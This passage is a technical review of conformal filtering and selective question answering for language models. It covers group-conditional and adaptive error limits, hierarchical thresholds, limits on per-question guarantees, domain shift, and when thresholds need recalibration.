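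Their formula g(x) comes from quantile regression. If an answer's own threshold is above g(x) by an amount r, the loss is (1 − α)r. If it is below g(x) by r, the loss is αr. With an error limit α of 10%, setting g(x) too low produces nine times as much loss as setting it too high by the same amount, so the best fit is above about 90% of the answers' thresholds.

If a group has its own adjustable term in g(x), about 10% of the answers within that group will also have thresholds above g(x). Raising the term slightly reduces the loss for answers whose thresholds are above g(x) and increases it for those below. The loss is lowest when the two effects cancel, which happens when about 10% of the group's answers are above. This also works for overlapping groups, because each has its own term.

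The new answer's own threshold is unknown, so the method tries possible values S, includes each one in the fit, and uses the largest S that doesn't exceed the fitted value. This treats the new answer like the calibration answers, as exchangeability requires. With a small random adjustment, the result is

P(no false claims | the question is in group G) = 1 − α

for every group G in the formula. The probability still averages over calibration sets. If g(x) contains only a constant, the method reduces to the ordinary filter.

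Cherian and colleagues tested this on biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote of 8,516 people. A language model labeled the claims using passages from Wikipedia. The feature was how many views the subject's Wikipedia page had in January 2023. Because the claim scores separated true from false claims poorly, an answer counted as a success if it kept at most three false claims.

The failure rate varied with the subject's popularity under a single threshold, but the new method kept it close to the target in every popularity group, including people with fewer than 100 views, who made up 1.5% of the data. It did this by keeping more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones.

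### An error limit that adapts to the answer

Filtering answers to difficult questions more strictly can leave little text. When asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a short paragraph, and the ordinary filter with a 10% error limit deleted nearly all of it. Cherian and colleagues' second method kept almost the whole paragraph but gave only a 63% probability that what remained contained no false claims.

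1. On separate data, find the lowest error limit at which the filter keeps at least 70% of each answer's claims.
2. Fit a formula that predicts this limit from the answer's features. For medical questions, they aimed for a limit high enough for 85% of answers and kept it between 10% and 50%.
3. On fresh calibration data, fit the filtering threshold with each answer's own limit in the loss.
4. Show the user the filtered answer and the probability that it contains no false claims.

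The stated probabilities need to be calibrated. Of the answers given a probability between 70% and 75%, between 70% and 75% should contain no false claims. This requires g(x) to have a term for each such range. Without these terms, answers stated at 60% and at 80% could both be free of errors 70% of the time, and the average would still be right. In a simulation with only a constant term, the stated probability had no relation to the actual one.

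### Training the claim score

A better score lets the filter keep more claims at the same error limit. Cherian and colleagues combined four scores: the frequency of a claim in repeated samples, the model's stated confidence, the probability it gives to "true", and the claim's position in the answer. They chose the weights by training through the conformal step. In each round, they split the training data at random, calibrated a threshold on one part, and adjusted the weights to keep more claims in the other.

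This is difficult for two reasons. The first is that the number of claims kept changes in jumps, so they replaced each keep-or-delete decision with a smooth curve. The second is that the threshold changes whenever the weights change. But quantile regression fits a few calibration points exactly, and the threshold is a linear function of those points' scores. Its derivative is therefore easy to calculate as long as a small change in the weights leaves the same points fitted.

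Training with only a marginal guarantee can worsen coverage for some groups. In a simulation, it produced shorter prediction intervals but very poor coverage where the data varied most. Training with a feature-dependent threshold kept coverage close to the target throughout.

The main test used about 4,300 medical questions from four collections, with answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. At a 10% error limit, the trained combination kept an average of 39% of claims, compared with 24% for the frequency score alone. Using four scores instead of one could explain part of this gain, but the trained combination also did substantially better than an equally weighted mixture.

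With the adaptive limit, the filter kept at least 70% of the claims in most answers, and the stated probabilities, which ranged from 50% to 85%, closely matched the observed rates. For biographies with no false claims allowed, the stated probability was rarely above 50%, which is accurate but of limited use to a reader.

GPT-3.5-Turbo produced the medical labels by checking its own claims against reference answers partly written by language models. The probabilities therefore measure agreement with those references, which can differ from medical accuracy.

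### Many overlapping groups

Cherian and colleagues' biography groups all came from one feature and did not overlap. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (Liu and Wu, 2024) used 77 overlapping groups, formed from single attributes and pairs of attributes in Wikidata, a public database. Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct wrote biographies of 8,541 people who appear in Natural Questions.

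Ordinary conformal filtering came very close to its coverage targets overall, but within groups the gap between actual and target coverage averaged up to 10 percentage points in some settings. Liu and Wu tried two corrections. The first is quantile regression with a term for each group. The second starts with a common threshold, finds the group with the largest coverage error after weighting by group size, and gives that group's members a new threshold. It then repeats the search, because changing one group's threshold also affects the groups that overlap with it.

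Both corrections reduced the average group error for both models and all three confidence scores tested. The improvement was larger for the confidence scores of individual claims. After ordinary recalibration of Llama's frequency scores, the typical gap between score and accuracy was about 1.5 percentage points overall but 24 points in the worst group. Adding group terms reduced the worst gap to about 8 points and slightly reduced the overall gap.

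### A hierarchy of groups

Salem and colleagues arrange groups of questions in a tree, with all questions at the top, then subjects, then levels of difficulty within each subject. The system first tries the threshold of the most specific group. If that group has no certified threshold, or the answer fails it, the system tries the next broader group. Each broader group is calibrated only on questions that its subgroups left unanswered, because only those questions will reach it in use. Dividing the permitted failure probability among the groups is meant to make all their limits hold at the same time.

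The main test used 1,172 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. These have no subject labels, so the groups were three bands of the model's confidence. The table shows results over 500 random splits. The target was to keep selective risk at or below 10% at least 95% of the time.

| Model | Answer rate, one threshold | Trials over the limit | Answer rate, hierarchy | Trials over the limit |
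|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 11.0% | 47.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 9.0% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 3.0% |

Salem and colleagues attribute the excess failures with one threshold to the small calibration set, but the binomial bound holds for any sample size. Their selection rule and sampling error in the test halves' error rates seem more likely causes. The rule picks the loosest passing threshold out of 100, but bounding each threshold separately does not justify that choice. The proof for the hierarchy relies on the same rule.

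The hierarchy lowers error rates mostly by answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues set a single threshold to give the same answer rate, the worst group exceeded the limit in 1.0% of trials for Qwen3-4B, the same as with the hierarchy. For Llama-3.1-8B, it did so in 2.0% of trials with the single threshold and 2.2% with the hierarchy. The hierarchy's practical advantage is that it finds a safe answer rate automatically. On the harder MMLU-Pro questions, where Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B were wrong more than half the time, neither model could answer any questions within the 10% limit.

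### Why no method can guarantee every question

Dividing questions into smaller and smaller groups would lead to a guarantee for each question, but such a guarantee is useless without further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates a proof of this by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. For numerical outcomes, any distribution-free method that guarantees coverage at every point must give intervals of infinite average length, except at points that recur with positive probability.

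A method whose coverage guarantee holds for each individual question has to return sets that include almost any answer, because the calibration data almost never include the new question. Suppose a method usually leaves answer y out of its set for question x. Now imagine a second world that differs only in that y is the right answer to x and to a tiny range of questions around it. Calibration data from the two worlds would almost always look the same, so the method would usually leave y out in the second world too and miss the right answer. To be valid in both worlds, it has to include y with probability at least 1 − α. The same argument applies to every possible y.

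A question that users ask often enough is an exception, because it can form its own group. For other questions, a method has to assume that similar questions behave alike, as the nearest-neighbor method for next tokens does.

One compromise is to guarantee coverage for every group above a certain size, without naming the groups, but Barber and colleagues show that this is nearly as demanding. Suppose a doctor wants at most 5% errors in any group that makes up at least 10% of patients. An overall error limit of 5% × 10% = 0.5% is enough, since even if all the errors fell in one such group, its error rate would be at most 5%. They prove that no distribution-free method can do meaningfully better than this crude solution, which requires very wide intervals. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes similar limits on distribution-free inference about the mean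 or median outcome for given features.

Useful guarantees are possible when the user restricts the groups in advance, as Cherian and colleagues do. The choice of groups matters a great deal, because a weakness in an unnamed group can remain hidden.

### Questions on unfamiliar topics

Group guarantees still depend on new questions coming from the same source as the calibration questions. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied what happens when half of the new questions come from a different source. They trained BERT, an early language model, to find answers in Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, then tested it on a mixture of SQuAD and one of five other question sets, which included trivia and news.

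The model was right on 81% of the SQuAD questions and on 18% to 48% of the unfamiliar ones. Its probabilities were lower on the unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to reflect its lower accuracy. An answer with a probability of 0.6 was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on unfamiliar questions. A single threshold therefore accepted too many answers to unfamiliar questions.

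Kamath and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether an answer was right, using the five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer. Its training data included questions from an outside set other than the one in the test. The table shows the answer rate at two levels of accuracy, averaged over all 20 pairs of outside sets.

| Confidence score | Answer rate at 80% accuracy | Answer rate at 90% accuracy |
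|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Model's probability, after training the model on outside questions | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD and outside questions | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the original model's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The outside questions helped most when they resembled the test questions. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use text from web pages, helped each other, but no other set helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. These results show a better ranking but don't guarantee accuracy, because finding the threshold for 80% accuracy required labels from the test mixture. The classifier's advantage nearly disappeared when all the test questions came from one source.

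### Testing whether a question fits

Another approach is to decline questions that look unlike the calibration set. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, measure how uncertain the model is about each question by the entropy of its answers. If u is the uncertainty for the new question and uᵢ the uncertainty for calibration question i, they calculate

p = (1 + number of calibration questions with uᵢ ≥ u) / (n + 1)

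and decline the question if p is low. With 99 calibration questions and a cutoff of 5%, the system declines when at most four of them were as uncertain as the new one.

They tried this with LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. They calibrated on psychology questions with an error limit of 28%, but the prediction sets missed the right answer for 83% of mathematics questions, the worst result among the other subjects. After the system declined the questions that failed the test, the error rate on the remaining mathematics questions was 15%.

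This is a useful warning, but a question can pass the test without coming from the same source. The test detects only unusually high uncertainty, so a confident error on an unfamiliar topic passes easily. The 15% also covers only the questions the system kept. With psychology or biology questions for calibration, a stricter version of the test left prediction sets with exactly one option and, in most other subjects, no errors. This suggests that it kept mainly easy questions.

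Wang and colleagues also interpret error rates slightly above the limit within a subject, such as 10.2% against a 10% limit on health questions, as evidence of outliers. But they split those questions at random, so the two halves were exchangeable, and sampling error is a more likely explanation.

### What to recalibrate

When the model changes, its answers and confidence scores change too. The calibration questions and reference answers are still usable if users' questions haven't changed and the new model hasn't trained on the calibration data. The new model has to answer the calibration questions, and someone has to judge those answers before a new threshold is set. A trained score, such as Cherian and colleagues' combination of scores, may also need new weights.

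A model compressed to use less memory also needs a new threshold. Salem and colleagues recalibrated after reducing the precision of their models' parameters from 16 bits to either 8 or 4. The average selective risk stayed below 10%, but Gemma-3-4B's answer rate fell from 29.4% to 5.8% at 4 bits.

Changing the prompt can disrupt a calibrated threshold as much as changing the model. When Salem and colleagues switched Qwen3-4B to a prompt that asked for reasoning but kept the old threshold, the selective risk rose to 20.3%, above the 10% limit. Recalibration reduced it to 6.7%, but the answer rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. With a more formally worded prompt, the selective risk was 7.8% with or without recalibration. The user can't know whether a new prompt requires recalibration without labeling some of the answers it produces.

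A change of users can alter the mix of familiar questions or bring new ones. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a set in which half were hard. A single threshold for all questions exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. Each model's own confidence defined the difficulty levels, which might have exaggerated the problem. When another model's confidence defined them, the figures were 31% and 36%. Separate thresholds for each level exceeded the limit in at most 2% of trials for these two models.

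Separate thresholds help because a limit that holds in every group also holds for any mixture of the groups. In the opening example, if each group had its own 6% limit, the overall rate would stay within 6% even if half the questions became rare ones. Cherian and colleagues prove a more general version for any change in the mix that the features in g(x) can describe. Both results assume that the model's error rate on each kind of question stays the same.

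Entirely new kinds of question need new labels. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B from MMLU-Pro to ARC-Challenge, the old threshold was safe but too strict, and the model answered only 28.8% of questions. With 25 labeled ARC questions, no new threshold could pass. With 100, the model answered 55.9%, and with 500, 70.4%. Moving to harder questions is more dangerous. A threshold set on easy questions gave Qwen3-4B a selective risk of 23.3% on questions that another model found hard.

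The person or program that judges the answers can change too. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels at random, Qwen3-4B's answer rate fell from 84.9% to 56.6%, and no trial exceeded the limit. Most of the confident answers are right, so random flips mainly mark right answers as wrong, which makes the threshold stricter. A new judge that accepts more wrong answers would make the threshold looser.

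Some changes affect neither the questions nor the scores. After an election, people may ask "Who is the prime minister?" just as they did before, and a model may name the previous one with the same confidence. A test like SConU's would not detect the change, and the user would need newly labeled answers to see that the error rate had risen.
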